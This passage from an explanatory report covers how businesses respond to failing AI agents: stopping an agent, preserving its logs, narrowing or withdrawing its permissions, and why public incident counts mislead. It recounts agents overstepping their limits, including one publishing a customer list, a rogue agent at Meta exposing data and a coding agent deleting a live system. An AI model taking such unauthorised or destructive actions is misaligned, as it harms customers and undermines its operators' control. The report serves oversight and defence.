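If staff tried to reverse the payments before stopping the agent, it could keep making new ones, and if they hadn't copied the logs first, their corrections could obscure what it had done. But some harm needs immediate action. When an agent has published a customer list, one person should take the list down while another saves the records.

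The shop has good reason to narrow the agent's permissions because it knows what caused the fault, can reproduce it, and lost at most $600. It could restore the previous version, require a supervisor's approval for each refund, and run the delayed-confirmation test on any new version. Once the agent passes, it can repeat the later stages of the rollout.

Withdrawal makes more sense if nobody can explain the failure or if the agent got past one of its limits. The shop accepted an imperfect agent because the payment system would stop it at $2,000 a day. If the agent had paid out $5,000 in a day, the shop would no longer have a sound reason to trust it with money.

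The Forum wants organizations that retire an agent to disable its tools, remove its credentials, close any automated processes that depend on it and give its tasks to a person or another system. Otherwise a forgotten process may keep running, or customers' complaints may go to an inbox that nobody reads.

### What to prepare beforehand

The person on duty at 2 a.m. can't invent this procedure. The shop needs to have several things ready:

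- Anyone on duty may stop the agent, but only the risk owner may restart it. A needless stop delays a few refunds, while a hesitant employee may let a serious failure continue.
- The agent has its own account, and IT keeps a list of every credential and connection it uses. If it shared an account with the warehouse software, revoking its access could also stop deliveries.
- The agent can't write to its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this, and its example of the deleted firewall records shows why.
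- Staff have restored a backup and returned to an earlier version of the agent at least once, so that they know both work.
- The vendor's contract sets out how soon it must report an incident, which records it must provide and who pays for damage. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recommends settling these terms in advance and warns that they don't replace the company's own legal duties.

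The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically limiting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, which software can do while staff are asleep. For example, the shop's payment system could start requiring approval for every refund once refunds reach $1,800. A busy sale would sometimes trigger the limit by mistake, but that would only create some extra work for a supervisor.

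Staff who can do the agent's job are the hardest backup to keep ready. A retailer that has let all its refund clerks go will be reluctant to turn the agent off. A retailer could instead keep a smaller trained team, let the agent continue to draft replies during a suspension, and tell customers to expect delays.

People also have to report problems promptly. Segal points out in The Jerusalem Post that an employee tricked by a fake job interview has a reason not to report it, because that would reveal the job search. Segal advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish such reports. Convictional's agent policy includes a similar promise for incidents.

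### What incident reports can show

These incidents show that approved tools can do serious harm, but not whether approved or hidden agents are more dangerous. An approved agent is much more likely to leave a log, have an owner and get a formal review when it fails. A hidden agent may delete a file or leak a contract without anyone learning that an agent was involved.

Even the failures of approved agents often become public by chance. Amazon reviewed the December outage internally, and the details came from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A journalist, Mann, made the Meta incident public in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Binance, by contrast, would have struggled to hide a $6.3 billion theft. Smaller failures at companies whose employees don't talk to the press are probably missing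 from any public count.

Companies and journalists may also classify the same event differently. The Financial Times described the December outage as an AI failure, while Amazon called it an access-control failure. Before the March meeting about Amazon's shopping site, someone deleted a reference to AI's role from an internal document, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026).

Incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is a database entry with an AI-generated summary, based on a news article. Its explanation refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but Axios describes the agent as an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. A researcher counting OpenClaw incidents could include this one by mistake.

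The next table shows how little one can conclude from a count of known failures. An invented company has 1,000 approved agents and 200 hidden ones, and learns of 16 failures among the approved agents and two among the hidden ones.

| | Approved agents | Hidden agents, if the company learns of 10% of failures | Hidden agents, if it learns of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
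| Known failures | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of failures the company learns of | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Actual failures | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Failures per 100 agents | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |

The same two known failures could mean that hidden agents fail five times as often as approved ones, or that they fail less often than approved ones. The company would also need to know how bad each failure was, and available estimates of breach costs don't separate hidden agents from other unapproved AI.

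A company could get a better answer by searching a random sample of work computers and accounts for agents, then checking the hidden agents' actions as thoroughly as it checks those of approved agents. The search would still miss agents on home computers that act through an employee's browser.

A single well-documented incident can be useful even without incident counts. For example, an employer that reads about the Kiro incident can check the same day whether its own coding agent has permission to delete a live system.
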